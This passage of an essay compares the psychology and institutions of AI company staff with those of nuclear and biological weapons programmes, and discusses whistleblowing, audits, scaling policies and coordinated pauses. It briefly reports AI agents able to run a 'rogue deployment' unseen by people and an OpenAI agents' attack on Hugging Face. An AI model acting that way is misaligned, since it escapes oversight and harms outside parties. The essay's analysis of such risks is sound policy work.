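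Nobody has published the real departure rates. Kokotajlo estimated in August 2024 that about half of the roughly 30 people working on AGI safety at OpenAI had left in the preceding months, a faster rate than in the example. However, that year was unusually turbulent, and Kokotajlo is a critic of the company. His estimate also doesn't cover how many other employees left in the same period, and selection depends on the difference between the two groups' departure rates.

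### Worried people who move or arrive

Some people who left OpenAI over safety joined a competitor. Leike signed *Pacing the Frontier* as an employee of Anthropic. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, left for Anthropic in August 2024, saying he wanted to concentrate on alignment, and signed as chief scientist of another AI company, Thinking Machines. These moves don't change the share of worried people in the industry. Others do leave the frontier companies, as Jacob Coxon said he would. Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's work on AGI readiness, left the company (Fortune, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, 2024) and went on to do independent policy research.

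People worried about AI also join the companies building it. Before OpenAI hired them, Korbak had worked on alignment at Anthropic, Wang had led a team at the British government's AI safety institute, and Balesni had helped found Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Korbak and colleagues count 394 OpenAI employees among the signers of the July letter, two years after the departures of 2024. OpenAI clearly still has employees who want the option to slow down, though they may be a smaller share of its staff than before the departures.

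When worried staff change companies, they become concentrated in some and scarce in others. This may explain part of the difference between Anthropic, where about 10% of employees had signed on the first evening, and OpenAI, where about 3% had. This concentration may be good for safety if worried researchers get more done among colleagues who agree with them and publish methods that everyone can use. But it also leaves fewer people at the company they thought more reckless to object the next time it hurries a test. If that company is ahead, their move could increase the total risk.

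### Can a company act against its own staff?

Some critics argue that an AI company could take a risk that nearly everyone working for it opposes. In a hypothetical case, a company must either release a model that has a 10% chance of killing everyone or wait and go bankrupt. Its shares would be worthless whether it went bankrupt or everyone died, so a company that followed only its financial interests would release the model, the only option with a chance of profit.

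Suppose every employee would rather delay a release. If an engineer refuses to carry it out, they lose their job and the manager asks someone else. The employees could stop the release if they all refused, but each would need to be confident that the others would refuse too. The company can make this harder by hiring people who rarely speak up, or by confining knowledge of the danger to a small, isolated team. These habits can become common without anyone planning them, because companies that have them may meet more deadlines and outgrow the rest.

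The argument shows that this could happen, but not that it does. It treats a company as following only its financial interests, which leaves out that the owners would die too. It also assumes that engineers are easy to replace, which is least true of the best ones. A more serious weakness is the assumption that most of the staff object. Many employees of AI companies accept the "if not us, someone worse" argument and so want their company to survive. If they support the release for that reason, the company is doing what they want, and the problem is their reasoning.

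The argument is also hard to test. If a company's hiring records showed no preference for people who doubt the danger, a critic could say that interviewers favour them indirectly by looking for "culture fit". That might be true, but the critic could explain away any such evidence by suggesting a subtler filter. An anonymous staff survey taken before a disputed release would be better evidence, because it could show whether most of the staff opposed the release.

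Employees have coordinated successfully at least once. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and he was back within five days. Their ability to organize this in a weekend shows that staff have some power. But they were defending their chief executive, and many also stood to gain from a planned share sale that his departure had put in doubt. Refusing to release a profitable model would require them to act together against their own financial interests. Employees who protested Project Maven did get Google to give up paid work, but the contract was small for such a rich company.

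## What the weapons studies predict about AI staff

If AI companies resemble the weapons programmes, the earlier cases imply seven things about AI staff. In the table, "untested" means nobody has published evidence that could show whether the prediction is correct.

| Prediction | Historical case | Verdict for AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Insiders stop feeling the danger | Livermore designers, who said they had no nightmares about nuclear war | Contradicted for staff who speak publicly, untested for the rest |
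| 2. Newcomers learn the justification on the job | Apprenticeship at Livermore, KGB briefings at Biopreparat | Untested |
| 3. Work continues after its first reason lapses | Los Alamos after Germany's surrender | Untested, because the rivals are still there |
| 4. A technical breakthrough wins over objectors | The hydrogen bomb design of 1951 | Untested, though some staff comments point the other way |
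| 5. Secrecy inflates beliefs about rivals | The Soviet biological weapons programme | Supported, by two anecdotes |
| 6. Dissent is strongest where work is slack or other jobs exist | The Chicago poll of 1945, the mirror-life scientists | Contradicted on slack work, untested on other jobs |
| 7. Few leave, and they leave quietly | Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos | "Few" is untested, "quietly" contradicted since 2024 |

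### Do insiders stop feeling the danger?

Livermore's designers trusted deterrence, so anyone who accepted the laboratory's justification had little left to fear. The usual justification at AI companies, "if not us, someone worse," gives employees who accept it a reason to stay afraid. It is a good reason to build AI only if AI is dangerous, because otherwise it would hardly matter which company built it first. An employee who stopped believing in the danger would lose the main reason for working at a careful company.

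There were people like this in the nuclear age, but they were strategists. Daniel Ellsberg joined the RAND Corporation, which advised the US Air Force, in the late 1950s, when its analysts feared a Soviet surprise attack within a few years. In his memoir, *The Doomsday Machine*, he recalls that he and a colleague, both in their late twenties, didn't join RAND's generous pension plan because neither expected to live to collect. Ellsberg's fear gave him a reason to work harder, and he worked seventy-hour weeks in his first summer there. He called it "an enlivening burden" to believe that he and his colleagues knew more about the danger than the president did.

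The strategists Carol Cohn met a generation later were calm. AI staff may be at an earlier stage, and may grow calmer if years pass without a catastrophe.

Anthropic shows little sign of this yet. When the journalist Kevin Roose visited in 2023, he found that "dread was a dominant theme", in a passage quoted by Willison. Roose felt like a food writer at a trendy restaurant whose kitchen staff would talk only about food poisoning. In July 2026 Max Kaufmann of Anthropic, commenting on *Pacing the Frontier*, reported being "personally quite scared of the pace of progress". An anonymous colleague was terrified that society was so unprepared, and wrote that people inside the companies were debating whether AI would advance itself beyond human control "in two years or four". Anthropic has grown a lot since Roose's visit, so these accounts don't show that any one person has stayed afraid for three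 years.

Staff who haven't spoken publicly may still fit the prediction. In The Guardian's *The office block where AI 'doomers' gather to predict the apocalypse*, safety researchers say that high pay and an irresponsible work culture have led some people to ignore the danger. Jasmine Sun told Zershaaneh Qureshi in an interview that "doomer" has become almost a slur in Silicon Valley for anyone who wants to slow down or regulate AI. This gives an engineer who wants colleagues' respect a reason to keep quiet about being afraid. Technical safety researchers seem to face less of this pressure, and they are the staff outsiders hear from most.

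### Candour, or a way of living with it?

AI staff who talk openly about the risk are doing the public a service, whatever their motives. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that they work with new models weeks before anyone else sees them, and see early results from future models months ahead. Their warnings are often about progress that governments know nothing about. The weapons designers of the 1980s rarely gave the public such warnings.

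But talking about the danger could also make it easier to stay. Cohn found that the more she talked about nuclear war, the less it frightened her. A person who has said publicly that the work might kill everyone may feel that they have done their part. At Anthropic they risk little by saying so, since Dario Amodei largely agreed with Jacob Coxon. paddo concludes that their disagreement was never about the facts.

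Many of the warnings also ask others to act, whether governments, rivals or outside institutions, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) observes. Bandura might call this displacement of responsibility, but if no company can slow the race alone, a responsible person would also ask for a common rule. A better test would be whether the people giving the warnings still supported a rule once it delayed their own company's next model.

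So talk about risk can be both candid and comforting, and the proportions probably differ from one person to the next. Coxon signed the July letter and resigned six weeks later, so in his case talking did not replace leaving. For others, the following evidence would help:

- **Costly choices.** Some employees who say they are afraid may move from making models more capable to making them safer, refuse a task, or give up shares. If they do these things no more often than colleagues who say nothing, their talk has little effect on their conduct.
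- **Changes over time.** Someone whose estimate of the risk rises from 10% to 30% should change something about their work, or be able to explain why not.
- **An experiment.** A researcher could ask half of a group of staff to write down how dangerous they think AI is, and then ask everyone how long a delay to their own project they would accept. If those who had written about the danger accepted shorter delays, that would suggest that stating it relieves people of the need to act.
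- **Private plans.** Ellsberg's pension is better evidence of fear than anything he might have said at a conference. Whether AI staff save for old age would be harder to interpret, because many expect their shares to make them rich.

### Recruits, reasons and rivals

Many AI researchers knew about the danger before they were hired. Coxon had read about it at school. In Marketplace's *What our nuclear history can teach us about AI* (2023), the journalist Dylan Matthews says that histories of the Manhattan Project have become required reading among some AI researchers. Ken Alibek, by contrast, didn't know what job he was applying for. AI recruits may still come to believe on the job that their own employer deserves to win. To find out, someone would have to ask recruits on their first day which companies they trust, and ask again two years later.

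No AI company has yet learned, as Rotblat did in 1944, that the rival it feared was not in the race. Google, OpenAI and China are all real competitors. But people can argue for racing as long as there is anyone they trust less than themselves, so the argument may never lapse by itself. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wrote in July that the United States should avoid slowing down while competitors continue to advance. An agreement with China that outsiders could verify would be a good test of whether he and others who make this argument would stop if their competitors did.

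Testing whether breakthroughs win over objectors would require cases of people who refused to build advanced AI and then joined after an impressive result, and nobody seems to have collected any. In the comments on the July letter, progress mostly seems to cause alarm. Stephanie Chan of Google, who has worked in AI for a decade, described being surprised "again and again" by how fast it advances, and supported having the option to slow down. Alex Cloud of Anthropic no longer writes code, because Claude runs the experiments faster than Cloud ever could, and doesn't think the world is ready for where this may lead. The 1951 design made Oppenheimer's colleagues enthusiastic, whereas Cloud and Chan became more worried but also kept working.

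Ellsberg's years at RAND show how much secrecy can distort beliefs about a rival. American intelligence had expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred intercontinental missiles by about 1960. In 1961 a new estimate put the number at four, against about forty American ones, and the government classified it above top secret. Ellsberg had been working on what he later called an illusory threat. Officials can also underestimate a rival. The Soviets built an atomic bomb in four years, when American officials had expected it to take them about ten.

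At AI companies, the evidence is the false rumour about Anthropic that reportedly hurried the release of ChatGPT, and Coxon's remark about "excessive paranoia". Such mistakes should be easier to correct than the missile estimates were. Anyone can try a rival's model once it is on sale, and researchers who change employers know what their old colleagues were doing. A competitor's unreleased work and the Chinese government's intentions are much harder to check.

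### Who objects, and who leaves

Chicago's physicists held their debates after the urgent work had moved elsewhere, but AI staff have no such lull. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that safety teams "have to sprint to prevent new risks to society every few months". More than a thousand people still signed the July 2026 letter, compared with the 13 that The Spokesman-Review counted on the June 2024 letter about the right to warn. Signing was safer in 2026 because Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the letter, but people can clearly object without much free time.

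The other half of the prediction, that people object more readily when they could work elsewhere, is plausible. Sun says that people able to build frontier AI are extremely scarce, so most of them could find another job. But because nearly everyone at these companies could leave for another job, there is almost nobody to compare them with. A researcher might compare employees whose visas depend on their employer with colleagues who don't have that constraint.

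Coxon left publicly, and his posts had 169 million views within five days. paddo puts that at 28 times the audience for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024. Rotblat's reasons, by contrast, took forty years to become public. But outsiders can count only public departures. If ten of Coxon's colleagues had left for the same reason but said they needed a rest, nobody outside would know, and the companies don't publish figures on why people leave.

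### How AI work differs from weapons work

Governments ran the weapons programmes, while private companies build most advanced AI. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) reports that companies produced 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments two. Company staff usually own shares, which can make them far richer than any Los Alamos physicist could have hoped to become. The shares give them a reason to delay resigning and add to the suspicion that warnings about AI are marketing. Coxon told Mills that he, at least, no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

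AI researchers can change employers within weeks, which few Livermore designers could have done. This makes it easier to resign, but resigning achieves less if the person does the same work for a competitor the next month. AI staff can also usually explain their fears in public, within the limits of their contracts, whereas a physicist at Los Alamos would have risked prison for doing so.

The civilian benefits of AI are much larger than those of hydrogen bombs, although Edward Teller did look for civilian uses for the bombs. Kim and Lesher, in *No, AI is most certainly not the new Manhattan Project*, recall that he backed Project Plowshare, which proposed using them to blast out a harbour in Alaska and dig an alternative to the Suez Canal through the Negev desert. A nuclear physicist who disliked weapons could work on power stations instead. Klyman and Piliero argue that AI work can't be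 separated in this way, because the same system that helps scientists make new drugs could help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. An AI researcher can therefore sincerely hope to cure diseases while the same work adds to the danger.

AI staff would share the harm they fear. Nuclear war would also have killed many weapons designers, but only if a government decided to start one, and the designers trusted governments not to. AI staff fear losing control of a system, which could then harm them without anyone intending it. Jon Wolverton of Google wrote that AI "could easily do as much damage to its creators as to anyone else".

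AI engineers who believe their work is dangerous have strong reason, as a group, to be careful, but the danger gives any one of them almost no selfish reason to quit. Someone who resigns faces nearly the same chance of dying as before and loses the salary. Any good reason to leave has to come from concern for other people, or from a belief that one's own work makes a real difference to the risk.

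### Scholars and critics on the comparison

The film *Oppenheimer* prompted much of the published argument in 2023. Its director, Christopher Nolan, said that leading AI researchers saw the present as their "Oppenheimer moment". *AI's Oppenheimer moment?*, from the disarmament group Project Ploughshares, accepts the comparison and takes it to mean that researchers share responsibility for how others use their work. It also notes that people can draw the opposite lesson. Alex Karp, who runs the military software company Palantir, made the same comparison to urge American researchers to build AI weapons so that the United States stays ahead of China.

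An essay in Scientific American compares the incentives in weapons and AI research. It argues that most scientists care about their legacy, so young researchers learn what society values from a film about Oppenheimer or a Nobel Prize for AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI evidently hoped the film would have a similar effect, since he complained that it had missed its chance to "inspire a generation of kids to be physicists".

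Vice's *The People Building AI with 'Existential Risk' Are Really Not Getting 'Oppenheimer'* quotes that complaint as evidence that AI's builders see only the greatness in the story. It also argues that executives profit when investors and generals believe that AI is as momentous as the bomb. This profit motive is a good reason to be wary of executives who make the comparison, but the comparison could still be accurate. The article's other argument, that ChatGPT is just a "word calculator", is much less convincing now.

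Around 2019, Martin and Halina gave more careful objections in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*. The bomb's builders started from well-understood physics, had a clearly defined goal, gathered many of the world's experts in one project, spent about $30 billion in today's money, and were terrified of Hitler. AI researchers, they argued, had none of these. Their points about the science and about scattered expertise still have some force. Their point about money is weaker now, given an estimate Sun recalls that data centres and AI produced 39% of American economic growth in 2025. AI researchers now also have a comparable fear.

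Most of these objections concern the technology, but the seven predictions are about people. A physicist and an AI researcher might rationalize in the same way even if only the physicist works from settled theory. Martin and Halina do accept that technical experts in both fields have little say in how others use what they build. This may be less true of AI companies, where researchers are often founders and executives, but it probably holds for most employees.

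Kim and Lesher, a computer scientist and a physicist, object to the comparison because, they write, duty and patriotism drove the nuclear scientists, while greed drives AI development. The motives were more mixed than that. Livermore's recruits came for the lasers and the relaxed atmosphere, and some of OpenAI's first researchers turned down much higher pay elsewhere. Duty is also a less reassuring motive than it sounds, because it helped keep people at Los Alamos after Germany had lost.

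Kim and Lesher think worried researchers carry on because they feel powerless, and that Oppenheimer's fate helps explain this feeling. If the government could ruin someone so eminent without changing its policy, they argue, an ordinary scientist has little hope of changing it. They see a recent parallel at Google, which pushed out members of its Ethical AI team after they tried to publish a paper on the dangers of large language models. Kim and Lesher offer no interviews or surveys showing that researchers feel powerless. If researchers do, they may be underestimating their influence, because the companies that compete so hard to hire them would find it difficult to replace many at once.

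*Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, Stanford's centre for international security, warns that equating AI with a sudden nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. It suggests nuclear winter as a better analogy. Researchers who learn from the Manhattan Project that everything depends on who finishes first may become keener to race.

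## Institutional designs meant to counteract these mechanisms

Urging researchers to be more conscientious is unlikely to help much, because most of these mechanisms affect conscientious people too. Institutions can do more by changing what staff can find out and what happens to them if they object. Nobody has yet tested any of the designs below by comparing AI staff who had a protection with similar staff who did not, so the best evidence comes from other fields.

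| Mechanism | Design | Use at AI companies | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Outside evaluators who can publish | Since 2023, mostly voluntary | Pollution audits in India |
| Silence | Whistleblower protection and confidential reporting | New laws in California and the EU, and company policies | Aviation, corporate fraud |
| Shifting thresholds | Limits set in advance | Since 2023, with several revisions | The space shuttle |
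| "If not us, someone worse" | A verified slowdown | Proposals only | Arms control |
| Dependence on the employer | Easier vesting, paid exit, rights to refuse or stop work | Some changes to vesting and exit terms | Medicine, oil drilling, Amazon |
| Isolation | Dissenting peers and professional bodies | Open letters and public resignations | Milgram's experiments, Pugwash |

### Outside evaluators

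Joseph Rotblat knew that Germany had no prospect of building a bomb but could not tell his colleagues. An outside evaluator with access to a company's secrets and the right to publish could share that kind of news with the staff and the public at the same time.

The nonprofit METR has gone furthest with outside review. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning. They also shared non-public information, such as how they used the models internally. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people knowing.

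The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they "had no editorial control". METR also stated that the companies had removed nothing else important to its conclusions, except where the report noted it. This safeguard takes little effort and is useful because it tells readers whether the missing evidence would have changed the conclusions. METR takes no payment for its assessments, although its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* notes that companies give it access and free use of their models.

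An outside evaluator that needs a company's invitation still has a reason to soften its criticism. OpenAI let outsiders examine its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) in August. In September Sam Altman called giving evaluators "employee-like access" a great idea. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI dismissed the employee who had been METR's technical contact. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers, points out that OpenAI disclosed the attack only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. OpenAI kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it.

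Mandatory audits would not depend on a company inviting the auditors. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that OpenAI asked Congress in September to require independent assessment and incident reporting. But Axios reports that Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, responded to such calls in a post on X by pointing to the company's efforts to weaken or defeat audit requirements in states such as Massachusetts. OpenAI might sincerely prefer one national rule to many state ones, but it would also benefit if the state rules failed and Congress never passed a national one.

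The six companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They also aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the end of January. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows why it matters who hires the auditor. Factories there chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. The auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when the true figure was 59%. In a study published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly chose a group of factories for which they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their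 readings. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had complied, and the factories cut their pollution.

AI companies could pay into a similar fund. The rest is harder to copy, because a second auditor can check a chimney reading, while experts disagree about how to measure whether a model is dangerous. Few organizations can do the work, so evaluators can't be drawn at random from a large pool. Government evaluators would not depend on the companies, but they answer to others in government. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the American government's AI safety centre, a supposedly independent part of the Commerce Department, had to start reporting informally to a White House office.

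An outside evaluator with access to four rivals could also publish a comparison of how careful they are, though nobody has yet asked for one. Staff who say "if not us, someone worse" could then find out whether the others really are worse.

### Protecting people who report

Employees can help evaluators, who see only what they ask to see, by telling them what to ask about. Reporting dangers can be risky for employees, though estimates of the risk vary a lot. In a 1999 study of American whistleblowers, the sociologists Joyce Rothschild and Terance Miethe found that 69% had lost their jobs or had to retire. They had looked for people already known as whistleblowers, which favours dramatic cases. In a broader survey of American workers in 2011, the Ethics Resource Center found that 22% of those who had reported misconduct said they suffered retaliation. Most of them had presumably reported less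 serious problems, and to a manager. An AI researcher who tells the government that a new model is dangerous has more in common with the whistleblowers in the 1999 study.

Financial rewards also affect who reports wrongdoing. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 large corporate frauds and found that employees had exposed about 17% of them. In health care, where the law often gives whistleblowers a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of frauds, compared with 14% in industries without such rewards. No AI law offers an equivalent, and it is unclear where the reward would come from, since preventing a catastrophe recovers no money.

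The three main laws stood as follows in late 2026:

| Law | Status | What an employee may safely report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law itself |
| EU AI Act | Whistleblower rules apply from August 2026 | A breach of the Act |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US) | Proposed | A breach of law, or a "substantial and specific" danger |

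SB 53 sets a high threshold for the risks it covers. A risk must threaten more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) adds that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection. The final text covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. A pretraining engineer like Jacob Coxon might not qualify, although older California law protects employees generally when they report illegal conduct. SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and managers who can fix the problem, but not reports to an outside evaluator or a journalist.

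California's SB 53 does help with proof, which is often the hardest part. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Under the law, a covered employee only has to show that reporting a concern contributed to the punishment. The company must then produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway.

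The EU's general whistleblower directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of the AI Act. They may go to the press in some circumstances, for instance if the danger is imminent. But the directive does not cover dangers that break no rule, and it will do little for someone who works in San Francisco.

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would fill that gap by covering reports of security vulnerabilities as well as violations. Twenty-two groups backed it in June 2025, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. A year later, the tracker Legisletter's *S. 1792* still listed no action after the bill's referral to committee in May 2025. Its sponsors then proposed nearly the same text, with added protection for contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The amendment was still waiting for a vote in August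 2026. A separate Senate draft would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). If Congress passed that draft without whistleblower protections of its own, Californian staff could have less protection than they do now.

Companies' own policies can cover more people and more kinds of danger than these laws, but each company decides whether it has broken its own policy. OpenAI and Anthropic have both improved theirs. According to The Information, they have also lobbied against laws with whistleblower provisions, arguing that such laws could expose trade secrets. When a Berlin organization asked AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, one replied with a cease-and-desist letter. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts grade the companies, calls Meta's policy reasonable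 but says Meta undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, so its choice of criteria is not neutral, but a company's use of such an agreement is easy to check.

An internal report can also fail to lead to action. Two OpenAI employees warned executives about poor monitoring months before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI did not mention those warnings when it answered questions from members of Congress on 31 August. The lawmakers complained about this in the letter that Constantin describes.

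Aviation has the best-known system for getting reports to people who can use them. In December 1974 an airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided crashing. Their airline warned its own pilots, but nobody warned pilots at other airlines. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential safety reports for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates pilots. NASA cannot punish anyone, and it removes names from the reports. The FAA waives the penalty for most unintentional violations if the pilot reports within ten days. Pilots, controllers and others have sent in more than two million reports.

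Nobody can say how many crashes pilots' incident reports have prevented, because aircraft and training improved over the same decades. But people evidently trust the reporting system enough to use it. It works better for honest mistakes, such as an engineer's discovery that a monitor was off during a test, than for accusations against an employer. The American government's AI task force has so far been sterner. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, it told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Pilots report their mistakes because doing so makes punishment less likely, and AI companies may need a similar assurance.

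### How deviations become normal

In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan went through the records for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and found that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, although many people had concluded that they knowingly broke them under pressure.

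The designers assumed that gas would not damage the rings, but it did on the second shuttle flight, in 1981. Engineers found a plausible cause and showed in tests that a ring could lose much more material and still seal, so they classified the damage as an acceptable risk. When damage appeared again, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted, not with the original assumption of no damage. In 1985 gas burned past one ring and reached its backup, but the flights continued.

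Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". In her account, the cycle begins when a warning sign appears. People formally acknowledge the extra risk, review the evidence, formally accept the risk, and launch. A successful flight then becomes evidence for the next review.

The night before Challenger's last launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, advised against flying in temperatures far below those of any earlier launch. NASA officials challenged their data, which were incomplete, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice. Years of accepting damage to the boosters had reversed the burden of proof, so the engineers had to show that flying was unsafe.

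Vaughan's account can make the danger seem harder to see than it was. Six months before the disaster, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly had warned in a memo that the joint could cause a catastrophe and loss of life. But her main point still holds. Every relaxation had a technical justification that competent people had reviewed, so careful reasoning can't be relied on to protect a threshold. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after years of accepting damage from falling foam in much the same way.

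### Limits set in advance

A limit written down in advance gives people something to compare their current situation with. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into safety levels loosely based on those used in biological laboratories. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause if a model reached a level before the matching safeguards were ready.

The policy led Anthropic to apply its third level of safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, because the company could not rule out that the model would help people make weapons of mass destruction. About a week before the release, however, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard for that level to exclude theft by some insiders with privileged access. This may have been a sensible judgement about which thieves it could stop, but the timing gives reason for suspicion.

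The larger change came in February 2026, when version 3.0 dropped the promise to pause even if competitors did not. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it would not help anyone if the company stopped training models while rivals continued. Anthropic also argued that it was hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that no company could achieve the strongest safeguards alone. It replaced the promise with regular public reports on risk and a published plan for safety work.

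The evidence is mixed on whether these are reasons or rationalizations. Anthropic could have argued in 2023 that stopping alone achieves little, since it already had powerful rivals, yet it made the promise anyway. The promise later became much harder to keep. But Anthropic had also hoped in 2023 that other companies and governments would adopt similar limits, and by 2026 it had learned that they had done so only in part. This is new evidence about whether a lone pause would set an example, though it would be more convincing if Anthropic had said in 2023 that its promise depended on others following.

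In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, OpenAI said it would release only models whose risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards. In April 2025 it added that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI deserves credit for promising to announce any adjustment, since NASA's waivers were internal. But the clause makes the argument "if not us, someone worse" part of the company's policy. If every company had such a clause, one reckless release could lead all the others to relax their limits, even if each remained more careful than the developer responsible.

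The Future of Life Institute finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. It also objects that OpenAI's leaders can overrule the internal group that advises on safety. OpenAI did pause some training and testing in response to its agents' attack on Hugging Face, but a threshold is supposed to stop work before such an incident.

No safety framework can foresee everything, so companies need some way to revise theirs. A six-month wait before any relaxation took effect would let a company correct a badly chosen limit but prevent it from dropping one the week it became inconvenient. A company could also let an outside body decide whether it had reached a threshold, since staff who have spent a year on a model are poorly placed to judge.

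### A slowdown that rivals can check

Most of these revisions rest on the belief that rivals will keep building. An agreement under which all the companies slow down and can check on one another directly targets that belief.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that on 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier AI company to call for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have also endorsed the option. The Future of Life Institute notes that every such call is conditional on rivals in several countries stopping under terms that outsiders can verify. The proposals don't specify what would trigger or end a pause, or who would decide.

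Inspectors would have a harder job with AI than with nuclear tests, which shake the ground or leave debris in the air. A large data centre is easy to find, and inspectors could count its chips and examine records of how the company used them. But it is much harder to tell from outside whether the chips are training a stronger model or serving customers. Inspectors also could not see a new idea that gets more from the same chips.

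Verification needn't be perfect, though. Suppose a company gains *G* by secretly breaking the agreement and loses *L* if inspectors catch it. If they catch cheats with probability *p*, cheating pays only when:

(1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *L*, or *p* < *G* / (*G* + *L*)

Inspectors need a 20% chance of detecting cheating to deter it if the loss from being caught is four times the gain from cheating undetected, and an 80% chance if the gain is four times the loss. Someone who expects the winner of the race to be beyond punishment will think the second case is the realistic one. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, evidently does. "We can't pause," he said in September, because China wouldn't, and if China pulled ahead on AI "then nothing else matters". On that view, almost no inspection would be good enough. People who expect more gradual progress can accept much weaker inspection.

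Even without China, American companies that agreed to hold back better products would face a legal problem. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade, which this looks like, and good intentions are not a defence. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering endangered the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against it, holding that the law does not let an industry decide that competition itself is too dangerous. The courts have reason to be wary, since companies can also agree to delay things the public needs. In 1969 American carmakers settled a government lawsuit that accused them of conspiring to hold back pollution controls.

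Antitrust law is a bigger obstacle to a private pact than to a slowdown itself. Competitors may lobby together for a law, and a limit that the government imposes is not an agreement between companies. Congress could also grant an exemption for safety. *Pacing the Frontier* therefore had good reason to address the government. But this route also lets a company call for a coordinated pause while giving up little, as it waits for officials who have said they don't want one. Those officials have reasons beyond China, since roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to AI, according to Axios.

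### Making it cheaper to leave or refuse

Some employees could act on their doubts now if resigning cost them less. Suppose an engineer is due $1.2 million a year in shares. If the shares vest once a year, an engineer who resigns after eleven months loses $1.1 million for work already done. If they vest monthly, that loss is never more than $100,000. The engineer still gives up all future pay, but has much less reason to wait for a vesting date. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had stopped making new staff wait six months for their first shares. The change was apparently meant to attract recruits, but it should also make it easier for them to leave if they change their minds.

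An employer can also pay people to leave. Amazon has offered its warehouse workers between $2,000 and $5,000 to quit, reasoning that neither side benefits when someone stays who would rather leave. Nobody seems to have tried this for employees with moral objections. A year's salary for anyone who resigned over safety would make such resignations easier, provided that the employee did not have to promise silence, as OpenAI's exit terms required until 2024. It would also speed up selection, because the company would be paying its most worried staff to leave. Such a scheme makes sense for an organization that should shrink or close, but a right to refuse particular tasks is better if the aim is to keep objectors inside.

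Medicine has long experience with rights of refusal. Italian law lets doctors decline to perform abortions. About two-thirds of gynaecologists do so, and women in some regions struggle to find one who will perform the procedure. When enough people with scarce skills refuse, they can make the work itself harder to carry out. If only one person refuses, a colleague takes over the task, and the right of refusal might even help the company by keeping a skilled objector content and productive on something else.

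Stop-work authority goes further, because it lets one person halt everyone's work. It has a mixed record outside AI. On the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, anyone could stop a job they thought unsafe. On 20 April 2010, the crew misread a pressure test that should have warned them about the well. Nobody stopped the work, and eleven people died in the explosion. The authority didn't help because the crew had convinced themselves that the well was safe.

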